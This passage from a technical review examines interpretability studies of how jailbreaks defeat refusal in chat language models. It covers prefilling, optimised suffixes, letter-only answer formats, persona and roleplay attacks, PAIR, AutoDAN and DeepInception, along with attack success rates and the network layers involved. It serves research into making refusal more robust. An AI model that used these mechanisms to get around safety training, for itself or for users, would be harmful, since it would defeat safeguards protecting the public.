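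The same training lowered the success rate of optimised suffixes on AdvBench from 65.6% to 19.0%. This makes sense because suffixes are usually optimised to make an agreeable opening likely. But on the researchers' own set of requests, the rate only halved, from 36.5% to 18.4%, which fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that a suffix does more than produce the opening.

These results come from older Llama 2 and Gemma models, and later training methods affect more of the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged preference training with the standard form in three models. Between the 20th and the 100th token of a harmful answer, the staged version suppressed the harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly, and the models resisted prefilling better. Safety training is therefore often shallow because of how developers train models, and they can change that.

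### Inside a prefilled answer

Comparing probabilities shows where in an answer safety training has its effect, but not what happens inside the model when a prefill defeats it. Kwon studied this in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, published in July 2026, mainly using four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. When the answer began with a short phrase of agreement, Qwen 2.5 1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. The other three models refused 5% or fewer.

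A probe at the last prompt token gave average harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the requests that the models answered once the prefill was added. The requests that Qwen refused without the prefill scored about the same. The prefill comes after that token, so it could not have changed these scores. They show that the models already represented the requests as harmful before the prefill, so a weak harm signal doesn't explain why they complied.

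A milder prefill gave more informative results. Qwen refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29, and it was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores. The scores predicted refusal with an AUC of 0.63 at one layer and 0.72 at the best one, where 0.5 is chance. This is consistent with a contest in which the harm signal affects the outcome when the pull towards compliance is weak but not when it is strong. With only 70 requests, this is moderate evidence at best.

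Kwon then tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the activations of the answer's prefilled words and next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of this stretch raised refusal to 42%, and adding it over the whole stretch gave 41%. Adding it over the second half gave only 6%, even at double strength. Including the prefilled words was essential, because adding the direction only to the newly generated tokens restored at most 3% of refusals.

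Part of this recovery came from disturbing the model at all, whatever the direction. At a comparable setting, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals, while random directions of the same length restored 14% on average. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the answer with a typical one from either harmful or harmless prompts restored all refusals. That result is not evidence about the harm direction, but it fits the competing-pull view. The model seems to return to refusing once something disrupts its tendency to continue from the prefilled opening.

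In a more specific test, Kwon took the model's average early-answer activation on 260 harmful requests when it refused normally and subtracted the average under the prefill. Adding this difference to the first half of the answer on 100 other requests restored refusal to 74%, while a random vector of the same length restored none. On harmless requests with the same prefill, refusal rose only from 12% to 18%. The prefilled model can evidently still be made to refuse but, as in the earlier steering experiments, this does not show what the attack had changed.

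Kwon tested what the prefill does by blocking attention from the early answer tokens to the prefilled words. In Qwen, this raised refusal from 3% to 24% and lowered the share of answers with harmful content from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt resulted in 1% and 50%, respectively.

This result has two possible explanations. The prefilled words may actively suppress a mechanism that safety training created, or they may simply begin a text that the model continues as it would any other. Tests on the chat model alone can't distinguish these explanations, because blocking the words should restore refusal in both cases.

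Testing a base model can show whether the prefill works by suppressing refusal, because a base model has no safety training and therefore no refusal mechanism to suppress. In the base version of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the same block lowered harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the matched control left it at 64%. In the 7B base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% for the control. Most of the prefill's effect thus seems to be ordinary text continuation. Safety training affects which tokens gain probability when the block weakens that effect, and the chat model put about eight times as much of the freed probability on refusal tokens as the base model did.

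Without this control, the return of refusals would have seemed like good evidence that the prefill suppresses a safety mechanism. The control doesn't rule out a smaller effect of this kind in the chat model. The block also restored refusal in only about a quarter of cases. In the 7B chat model, refusals did not clearly return, although harmful content still decreased.

### Finishing a sentence that has begun

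Text already written also pulls the model toward continuing when the model wrote that text itself. In the puzzle jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model had about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal just after it restated the request in plain words. A little later, about 30% of sampled answers still avoided the details. Once the model gave the first specific detail, it nearly always finished the clause or sentence.

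The same pressure can keep a refusal going. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Claude's refusal of the harmless bomb-detection question mentioned advice about "creating" explosives, which nobody had asked for. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued instead with "bomb detection", the question's actual topic. The model had apparently started to refuse and then filled in a topic that would explain the refusal.

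These are single prompts, but they make it less likely that consistency is a weakness specific to safety training. A model tends to complete whichever answer it has started, so a jailbreak that controls the start exploits behavior that is otherwise useful.

### Continuation heads and safety heads

If continuation and refusal compete inside the model, different components might support each one. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, looked for such components among the attention heads of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They compared two prompts with the same harmful request and the same added text inviting an answer. The models usually refused when the added text was part of the user's turn, but complied much more often when it came just after that turn. Because the wording was identical, the difference must come from the position of the added text.

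The researchers swapped the output of one head at a time between the two runs and measured the effect on the next-token probabilities. If $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the distribution in the refusing run, $P_{\text{jb}}$ the one in the jailbreak run and $P_{\text{patch}}$ the one after the swap, a head's score is

$$\Delta = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P_{\text{jb}}) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patch}}).$$

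The score is high if the swap moves the jailbreak run back towards refusal. Deng and colleagues describe the opposite swap, from the jailbreak run into the refusing run, but that description is probably a mistake because it would give the highest scores to heads that have no effect.

Only a few heads had a large effect. The researchers removed each of the ten highest-scoring heads by setting its output to zero. They called a head a safety head if the jailbreak then succeeded more often, and a continuation head if it succeeded less often. Next, they amplified the heads. The table shows how often the jailbreak succeeded on Llama 2 with three heads of either kind amplified fivefold. MaliciousInstruct is another collection of harmful requests.

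| Requests | No change | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The safety heads and continuation heads have opposite effects partly because of how the researchers chose them, so a comparison with random heads is stronger evidence. Deng and colleagues built a defence that runs the model once with amplified safety heads and once with amplified continuation heads, then adds the difference between the two outputs to the normal output. On JailbreakBench, it lowered attack success from 26% to 11% in Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen. With randomly chosen heads, the rates were 24% in Llama 2 and 30% in Qwen.

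The experiments do not fully support the name "continuation head." The researchers measured how these heads affect harmful answers, but not whether they help the model continue harmless text. Removing a head that copies the topic of the request into the answer would also make a jailbreak fail. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, so the success rates mostly reflect whether the model started to comply.

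The safety heads seem to do different things in Llama 2 and Qwen. Deng and colleagues used a version of Zhao and colleagues' reversed task, where an agreeable answer means that the request is harmful. Llama 2 identified 89.0% of AdvBench requests as harmful normally, but only 51.5% without its safety heads, so these heads apparently help it recognise harm. Qwen identified 97.1% with or without its safety heads, but only 44.6% when they were amplified fivefold. Qwen's heads probably promote refusal words, which are the wrong answer to a harmful request in this task.

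When a jailbreak overcomes these heads in Qwen, the model may still recognise the harm and lose only the refusal. In Llama 2, overcoming them may also weaken the model's recognition of harm, so the effect of a competing pull would look like that of a disguise.

### Answers that must be a single letter

A required format can also compete with refusal, even if nothing in it encourages the model to be helpful. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, using WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each question both with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter, and as an open question without options.

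Llama refused some open-ended questions in most of ten attempts. When the same questions were multiple-choice, it almost never refused them, and it answered them correctly about as often as those it had never refused in open-ended form. Its refusals therefore depended on the form of the question rather than on a lack of knowledge.

The drop in refusals came mainly from the instruction to answer with only a letter, rather than from the options themselves. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that its first token would start a refusal was about 0.5 when the prompt contained the question and options but no instructions. Adding the letter-only instruction lowered this to about 0.05, while adding a sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The letter-only instruction had the same effect in the system prompt as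 in the user's message, and the effect held for three wordings.

Epifantsev and colleagues then tracked both answers through the network with a tuned lens, which estimates the model's next-token probabilities from the activation at each layer. On the open questions, the probability of the refusal token rose gradually from around layer 11 of Llama's 32 layers. On the multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter rose steeply between layers 15 and 18, while that of the refusal token stayed near zero in every layer.

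Something in the format seems to weaken the refusal signal before the letter can outweigh it. At layer 11, before the letter appeared, Llama's activations already had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of only about 0.035 to 0.038, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the open versions of the same questions and about 0.03 for harmless prompts. If the letter only outweighed refusal at the end, the refusal signal should have been near its usual level at layer 11.

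To test this competition directly, the researchers also ablated the ten heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and that of the refusal token rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The refusal token gained more than a proportional share of the freed probability, which would have raised it to only about 0.012.

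But 0.05 is far below 0.5, the level without the letter instruction. In Qwen, refusal didn't return at all, and the difference in the refusal direction was weak and noisy. The letter heads therefore explain a small part of the effect in one model. The heads also act after layer 11, so removing them could not have restored a signal that was already weak at that layer.

### Staying in character

In roleplay jailbreaks, the competing pull could be the character the model is playing. Most chat models are trained to play a helpful and harmless assistant, but they learned to write as many other characters during pretraining. If refusal is part of the assistant character, a model may be less likely to refuse when it is writing as someone else.

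Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, a study whose authors include researchers at Anthropic, looked for a direction that tracks this character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and bard, and as their normal selves. For each role, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the average for the normal assistant and the average over the roles that the model fully adopted:

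$$v = \mu_{\text{assistant}} - \mu_{\text{roles}}.$$

A high projection onto this axis means that the model is writing much as it does in its usual assistant role. The axis lies close to the main direction along which the roles differ. At least part of it seems to predate chat training, because two base models steered towards the assistant end more often described themselves as helpful people, such as therapists and consultants.

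Lu and colleagues tested the axis on jailbreaks with 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt giving the model a character likely to answer it. These prompts produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the assistant end of the axis reduced harmful answers considerably. The steered model usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing, such as suggesting a boycott where the character had recommended sabotage.

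Constant steering can push an activation further than it needs to go, so the researchers also tried a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum $\tau$ for the projection onto the axis and changes only activations that fall below it. With $v$ scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$h' = h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\, 0).$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 2. The rule leaves an activation with a projection of 3 unchanged, because $\min(1, 0) = 0$. For an activation with a projection of 0.5, $\min(-1.5, 0) = -1.5$, so the rule adds 1.5 along the axis and raises the projection to 2. The researchers set the minimum near the typical value for the normal assistant and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, and the models did about as well as before on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following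 and emotional intelligence.

The character therefore helps cause these jailbreaks. But about 40% of the harmful answers remained, and distance from the assistant is a crude measure of what a character will do. In Qwen, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. The experiments also do not show whether a character outweighs refusal or weakens the refusal signal.

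Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with a compliant-persona direction. In Llama, refusal on 313 harmful requests fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although more than half of the answers were incoherent or only partly leaked harmful information. The persona direction had a cosine similarity of only $-0.18$ with the refusal direction, so adding it did not simply subtract the refusal signal. Removing the persona component at layer 20 brought refusal back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. They conclude that the model still computes refusal, but the persona keeps it from being expressed in the late layers.

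The experiment's design makes this conclusion less secure than it appears from the numbers. The researchers added the persona at layer 20, so removing it at layer 20 mostly undoes their own change. Removing it at layer 18 had no effect because the persona had not been added yet. The results from later layers are more useful. Removing the persona at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, but removing it at layer 24 restored refusal only to 49.8%, so much of the persona's effect on refusal apparently occurs within a few layers of where it is added.

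They also combined the persona with extra refusal signal. Adding the signal at layer 14 left the refusal rate at 2.6%, while adding it at layer 22 raised the rate to 42.8%. A persona that blocks refusal late in the network would explain this difference. However, one judge scored the answers from the layer 14 test as almost harmless and another marked nearly all of them unsafe, so adding the signal that early may have damaged the output in some other way. None of these tests used an actual roleplay prompt, which could change the model in more ways than a single direction does.

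Persona and refusal are also not always separate, because changing a model's persona can itself weaken the refusal signal. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) finds that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards conscientiousness moves its activations away from the refusal direction and can make it more likely to give harmful answers.

### Telling a strong competitor from a weak refusal

The answer alone can't show whether refusal was outweighed or weakened. A model's final layer gives each token a score $z$, and the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores:

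$$\log \frac{P_{\text{refuse}}}{P_{\text{comply}}} = z_{\text{refuse}} - z_{\text{comply}}.$$

Suppose a plain request gives the refusal token a score of 5 and the compliant token a score of 2. A jailbreak can change the difference from 3 to $-1$ either by lowering the refusal score to 1 or by raising the compliant score to 6. Because the difference is the same in both cases, researchers have to measure the pull toward refusal and the pull toward compliance separately, at an earlier point in the network.

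*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which appears to be a later version of the *JailbreakLens* study, identified the components that contribute most to refusal on harmful prompts and those that contribute most to agreement on harmless ones, then checked how active both groups were during jailbreaks. Generally, the agreement components became more active and the refusal components less active. If this pattern holds, most jailbreaks both strengthen the pull toward agreement and weaken refusal, so neither change alone is a complete explanation.

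Earlier measurements can confuse a weaker refusal signal with a stronger competing one. Many studies measure refusal by cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which falls when the activation grows in any other direction. Let the refusal direction be the first axis. An activation of $(3, 1)$ then has a cosine similarity of 0.95. If a competing signal adds $(0, 6)$, the activation becomes $(3, 7)$. Its projection onto the refusal direction is still 3, but its cosine similarity falls to 0.39. Epifantsev and colleagues reported cosine similarities, so part of the drop they found could come from a stronger competing signal.

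Using projections instead would not fully solve the problem. Transformers rescale each activation to a standard size before the next component uses it, so a large competing signal also reduces the refusal signal that reaches later components. Outweighing refusal and weakening it are then partly the same process.

Activations are also harder to interpret once the answer has begun, because they then reflect the words at that position. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, the projection onto the harm direction at the start of the answer was 2.80 without an attack, 0.22 with the prefill, and $-0.82$ with an opening that announced a fun fact. The drop with the prefill therefore may not mean that the harm signal was suppressed. The harm information may still be available elsewhere in the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's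 turn makes this information much easier to read in the middle of a harmful answer.

Researchers can separate the explanations better by changing either the refusal signal or the competing pull while leaving the other alone. When Yu and colleagues restored only the refusal signal, the four attacks they tested stopped working, which counts against a dominant competing pull in those attacks. Other experiments removed the competing pull and left refusal alone. Blocking attention to a prefill and ablating the letter heads in Llama each brought back some refusals, but most answers stayed compliant in both cases.

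*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), which includes models that are not transformers, reports the effects of amplifying refusal and suppressing the persona in a roleplay attack. The attack succeeded 38.0% of the time with refusal amplified alone, 79.5% with the persona suppressed alone, and 17.5% with both changes. The persona evidently matters, because suppressing it helped once refusal was strong. But it can't be the whole cause, since the model still mostly complied when only the persona was suppressed.

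## Where in the network the decision is made

The four views imply different depths at which a jailbreak takes effect. If the jailbreak disguises the request, the model's activations should differ from those for the plain request starting at the layers that first represent the user's intent. If the model detects the harm but doesn't act on it, the two sets of activations should be similar at first and diverge in later layers. If a competing pull outweighs refusal, they may diverge only near the output. The single-signal view fits any depth, but it explains most if a few components in a known place write the signal.

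Studies use "where" to mean a layer at which a probe can detect a signal, a layer at which changing the activations changes the answer, or a component whose output adds the signal to the residual stream. These can be different places. For example, a probe at layer 20 may detect a signal that layer 8 wrote and that no later layer uses.

Models have different numbers of layers, so researchers compare layers across models by relative depth, which runs from 0% at the first layer to 100% at the last.

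### Two claims from 2024

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained simple classifiers on each layer's activations and found that they could distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones in the early layers. They concluded that models learn this distinction in pretraining, and proposed that safety training links it to a kind of negative emotion in the middle layers, which later layers turn into words of refusal. According to the summary in *JailbreakLens*, they found that jailbreaks break the link between harmfulness and negative emotion. This is an early form of the third view. The "emotion" is the least certain part of the account because it is an interpretation of the words that seem associated with middle-layer activations.

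Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that a small block of neighbouring layers in the middle of the network is crucial for telling harmful requests from ordinary ones. They first looked for the layers where activations for the two kinds of request begin to diverge. To help find the edges of the block, they then scaled the weights of candidate layers and checked how often the model wrongly refused harmless questions. Keeping the block's weights fixed during later fine-tuning helped preserve refusals.

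Scaling the weights changes the model's behaviour, so it is better evidence that these layers matter than a probe is. But the study was about fine-tuning, and a jailbreak prompt may act on different layers from those that fine-tuning damages.

### The same request with and without an attack

In a study of three Llama and two Vicuna models, He and colleagues followed refused requests and jailbreaks from seven attacks through the layers. They trained probes to tell 200 AdvBench requests from harmless rewrites of them. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the probes' accuracy was close to 99% from about layer 10 onwards.

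They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words that activation makes most likely. From about layer 18, the most likely words were ones such as "Sure" for harmless requests and words of refusal for harmful ones. Harmfulness could therefore be detected at much earlier layers than the words of the answer.

Under attack, the point of separation depended on the prompt:

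- DeepInception nests stories inside one another, and ReNeLLM rewrites a request as part of a task such as completing a table. With these attacks, no refusal words appeared at any layer shown, from layer 16 to the end.
- With one optimised suffix, "Sure" and "Sorry" were both among the five most favoured words, and "Sure" moved clearly ahead only in the last few layers.
- With one PAIR prompt, refusal words stayed ahead to the last layer, as they do for a plain harmful request. Any compliance had to begin later in the answer.

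The probes gave similar results in the late layers, where they classified DeepInception and ReNeLLM prompts as safe but AutoDAN and PAIR prompts as harmful. In roughly the first ten layers, they classified most jailbreaks as safe. This is weak evidence that the model represents those prompts as safe early on, because the probes were less accurate in these layers and had been trained only on plain requests.

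To find the components involved, He and colleagues measured how much each one directly raises the score of a refusal word over that of an agreeable word. If $F_c(x)$ is a component's output and $w_-$ and $w_+$ are the output vectors of the two words, the measure is

$$rs_c = F_c(x)\cdot w_- - F_c(x)\cdot w_+.$$

In Llama 2 7B, one attention head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal and one in layer 26 contributed most to agreement. The table shows their activity on a scale where 1 is the refusal head's usual level on harmful requests and the agreement head's usual level on harmless requests. GPTFuzz evolves new attacks from handwritten templates, and CodeChameleon encrypts the request inside a coding task.

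| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |

These figures only partly support the general pattern He and colleagues report, in which jailbreaks weaken refusal components and strengthen agreement components. Suffixes and PAIR left the refusal head at full strength, as the fourth view predicts, while AutoDAN and GPTFuzz hardly activated the agreement head. The suffix result differs from what Arditi and colleagues saw in Qwen 1.8B, where a suffix sharply weakened the heads that write the refusal direction. Both results may be right, because the two studies used different models and chose their heads differently.

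The study made no interventions, so it can't show whether either head affects the outcome. Its measure also favours late components, because it counts only how much a component directly raises a word's score. It would not count an early head's role in activating the refusal head in layer 21.

The name "refusal head" may also be too narrow. On harmless requests, the head's output favoured "Hi", "Hello" and "welcome", so it may help set the opening of any answer. The same two heads stood out in Vicuna 7B, which shares a base model with Llama 2's chat version. This suggests that pretraining had already given the heads something like these roles.

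He and colleagues report correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 between the activity of these heads and the probe's safety score for a jailbreak prompt. Some correlation is expected because the heads write to the same residual stream that the probe reads.

### A path from attention to MLPs

In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of how recognising harm leads to refusal. They propose that attention brings information about harm to the end of the prompt and that later MLPs turn it into refusal. They compared 18 Qwen, Llama and Gemma chat models (1 to 27 billion parameters) with their base versions, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless requests with closely matched wording.

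In all 36 models, probes trained on the outputs of attention blocks separated harmful from harmless requests better than probes trained on the outputs of MLPs, and the gap was largest in the early layers. The probes used each block's output at the token just before the answer. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made the two kinds of request easier to separate in the stream, while adding the MLP output made almost no difference.

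Next they measured refusal. The refusal evidence score applies the logit lens to an activation $h$ and compares a set $R$ of eight refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", with a set $C$ of eight compliant ones, such as "Sure" and "Here":

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)},$$

where $z_r(h)$ is the score that $h$ gives to word $r$. A component's writing score is the refusal evidence after its output is added minus the evidence before. Suppose an MLP raises the evidence from 1 to 4 on a harmful request and from −2 to −1 on a harmless one. Its writing scores are 3 and 1, and the difference of 2 is what it writes selectively in response to harm.

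Summed over all layers, MLPs did more selective writing than attention in every chat model. Each chat model's MLPs also did more of it than those of its base version, but harm was no easier to detect after training. Safety training therefore seems to have mainly strengthened the step from recognising harm to refusing, which is consistent with the third view.

To check whether a large writing score only meant that trained MLPs change the scores of all words more, Weng and colleagues replaced their word sets with 16 pairs of control sets of the same size. Half the pairs contained random tokens, and half contained tokens whose output vectors were also about as long as those of the original words. They divided the positive writing for the refusal words by the median for the control sets, so a ratio of 1 means no preference for refusal. The ratio rose from 1.10 in base models to 4.20 in chat models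 for MLPs, and from 0.77 to 1.63 for attention, so the MLPs had evidently become better at writing refusals in particular.

It is less clear at what depth the MLPs write refusal. In chat models, the last quarter of the network produced a median of 64% of the positive MLP writing, compared with 23% in base models, but only the chat models received their usual template. When both models in six pairs received the same plain text, the chat model's MLPs still wrote more refusal in every pair, but the share from the last quarter rose in only two. In Llama 3.1 8B, that share was 25% before training and 23% after. The template therefore affects where the MLPs write refusal, and safety training does not always concentrate it in late layers.

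The logit lens is also biased towards late layers here. A middle MLP could compute something like "decline this" in a form that later layers turn into words, and its writing score would still be near zero.

### Blocking the path

Weng and colleagues used patching to test whether attention affects refusal through the MLPs. They ran a harmful request and a matching harmless one, then copied the attention outputs from one run into the other at the layers where harm was easiest to detect. Copying from the harmful run generally raised refusal evidence on the harmless request, and copying from the harmless run generally lowered it on the harmful request.

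They then repeated the patch but restored the original outputs of selected later MLPs. If the effect of attention passes through those MLPs, restoring them should block it. For a final refusal evidence score $S$, the blocked share is

$$\frac{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{restored}}}{S_{\text{patched}} - S_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the patch raises the evidence from −2 to 3 and restoring the MLPs lowers it to −1, the blocked share is 4/5, or 80%.

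When the patch came from the harmful run, the MLPs blocked 64% of the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, 65% in Qwen3 8B and 82% in Gemma 4 12B, but only 19% in Qwen3.5 9B. Qwen3.5 9B uses a different kind of attention, and the proposed path explains little of the patch's effect in that model.

The researchers ran two controls. In one, they restored a random set of later MLPs. In the other, they chose the layers using half of the request pairs, then used the other half to compare restoring MLPs with restoring attention at those layers.

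| Model | Selected MLPs | Random later MLPs | MLPs, new pairs | Attention, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.4% | 49.3% | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.4% | 30.4% | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 82.3% | 73.5% | 82.8% | 19.2% |

The last two columns combine both patching directions. A negative share means restoring the outputs made the patch's effect stronger. Restoring MLPs consistently blocked more of the effect than restoring attention, which is good evidence for the division of labour. Restoring random MLPs also blocked a lot of it, especially in Gemma, so the computation seems to be spread over many MLPs beyond the selected ones.

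The attention patch also changed models' answers. Gemma 4 12B refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 after the patch and 16 once the MLPs were restored. Qwen3 8B refused 11, 39 and 14 under the same conditions. In Llama, patching attention from harmless requests into harmful ones raised compliance only from 8 to 10 out of 100, so a change in refusal evidence doesn't always change the answer.

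### Which part of the path jailbreaks affect

These patching experiments used plain requests. Weng and colleagues studied four jailbreak attacks on three models, measuring harm perception and the refusal decision separately. Their perception score averages the outputs of harm probes on selected attention layers, and their decision score averages the refusal signal that selected MLP layers write.

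ReNeLLM prompts succeeded most often. They had the lowest perception scores and fairly low decision scores, which fits the view that they disguise the request. PAIR and AutoDAN prompts had higher perception scores but produced a weak refusal signal, which fits the view that the model detects the harm without acting on it. Prompts with optimised suffixes had decision scores close to those of plain harmful requests and succeeded less often.

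These scores are averages for whole attacks, including prompts that failed, so the high decision score for suffixes may come mostly from failed suffixes.

The two scores seem to carry different information. Weng and colleagues built a system that uses signals from the selected layers, measured before the answer starts, to determine whether to add a reminder to be safe, helpful or both. Across eight models, it reduced the success rate of previously successful jailbreaks from 96% to 35%. Its average error, which weights jailbreaks and two kinds of wrongful refusal equally, was 30.3% with both MLP and attention signals, 35.0% with MLP signals alone and 38.1% with attention signals alone. The measurements are therefore useful for predicting failures, but these results don't show that either signal caused them.

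### Individual neurons

In *NeuroBreak*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied individual neurons in the MLPs. They built a visual tool for security researchers and tested it on Llama 3 8B with five attacks. The tool selects neurons in the top 1% for producing safe answers to jailbreaks, excluding any that are also in the top 1% for ordinary tasks.

Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. If that number is negative, a neuron whose vector points towards harm may push away from it. The tool sorts neurons by both the direction of the vector and the sign of the number. Here "harm" seems to mean a harmful answer rather than a harmful request, since every prompt in the data is an attack and the successful ones score as more harmful.

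In one case study, an outside expert used the tool to study how the model resists AutoDAN. The tool's graph showed successful and failed attacks starting to diverge in the middle layers, and from this the expert judged layer 11 of 32 to be the critical point. However, the graph shows only where the probe can separate the two groups.

The expert also tested causation by switching off neurons. Switching off the neurons that pushed away from harm in all layers lowered the share of attacks that failed from 0.6 to 0.2, with little loss on ordinary tasks. Switching off the neurons that pushed towards harm also lowered the share of failed attacks, to 0.5, although the expert had expected this to make the model safer.

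To explain this, the expert pointed to strong gradient links between some of these neurons in layer 22 and neurons in layer 32, and suggested that harm-aligned neurons help activate later safety neurons. A gradient link measures how sensitive one neuron is to small changes in another. The expert did not test whether these links account for the drop. A simpler explanation is that the tool had selected every neuron in both groups because it mattered for safe answers, so switching off either group could be expected to make answers somewhat less safe.

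### The first few words

A jailbreak can also succeed or fail after the last layer has produced the first word. He et al. describe an AutoDAN example in which Llama 2 7B began with an apology. The refusal head was strongly active for the first few tokens, then its activity faded and the model gave a useful answer.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, measured this timing in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 60 harmful requests with each of three attacks: optimised suffixes, DeepInception and a conversation that leads up to the request over several turns. At each step $t$, they took the average score of compliant words minus the average score of refusal words:

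$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t).$$

The margin crosses into refusal when $S_t$ falls below zero. It typically crossed early in failed jailbreaks, and late or not at all in successful ones. In 40.0% of failures and 7.7% of successes, the margin favoured compliance before the first word but favoured refusal when averaged over the answer. The time of crossing predicted success with an AUC of 0.784. The margin before the first word had an AUC of 0.680, so the outcome was already partly predictable before the answer began.

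The prediction was much better for some models and attacks than for others. For suffixes, the AUC was 0.519 on Qwen and 0.987 on Llama, although only five attempts on Llama succeeded. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and attack, the time of crossing had an AUC of 0.679, slightly below the 0.702 of a simple check for refusal keywords. The AUC was higher when all the combinations were taken together, but part of that higher figure must come from differences between them.

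Crossing below zero also does not reliably indicate refusal. Park and colleagues tested a rule that stops any answer that has not crossed below zero within five tokens. The rule cut the overall attack success rate from 39.6% to 13.1%, but it stopped none of the 41 successful multi-turn attacks, so those answers must all have crossed early even though the model complied. It also stopped no answers to plain harmless questions, which implies that ordinary helpful answers cross early too. One likely reason is that the method splits refusal phrases into tokens, some of which are common in any English text.

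The timing pattern therefore holds mainly for suffixes and DeepInception. It also can't distinguish a late decision from an early one that takes time to appear in the text. In Llama, the margin tended to change one token earlier than the activation along a refusal direction. Park and colleagues attribute this to feedback from the words already written.

### How precise the location is

Several of these studies used 32-layer Llama models, so their layer numbers can be compared directly, give or take one for differences in counting.

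| Finding | Model | Layers | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes separate harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly | Llama 2 7B | From about 10 | Readable |
| Successful and failed attacks diverge | Llama 3 8B | About 11 | Readable, judged from a display |
| Attention outputs reveal harm best | Llama 3.1 8B | 11–13 | Readable; patching them shifts refusal evidence |
| MLPs begin sustained refusal writing | Llama 3.1 8B | 14–18 | Produced; restoring them blocks the patch |
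| Words of refusal or agreement appear | Llama 2 7B | From about 18 | Readable |
| Strongest direct effect on the opening words | Llama 2 7B | 21–26 | Produced, with no causal test |

The order is plausible: a request's harmfulness becomes detectable in the activations about a third of the way through the network, MLPs begin turning that signal into refusal near the middle, and the last third forms the wording of the response. The roleplay study described under the third view fits this order, since the attention heads that most affected harmful compliance were in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. That study intervened during an actual jailbreak, so it is stronger evidence about attacks than any row in the table.

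The depths differ in other models. The next table converts the layers that Weng and colleagues selected into relative depths.

| Model | Attention layers that reveal harm | MLP layers that write refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35–42% | 45–58% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 44–56% | 68–76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51–60% | 60–66% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53–60% | 68–74% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61–66% | 85–88% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67–70% | 52–93% |
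| Qwen3.8 27B | 67–76% | 75–84% |
| Qwen3 14B | 97–100% | 100% |

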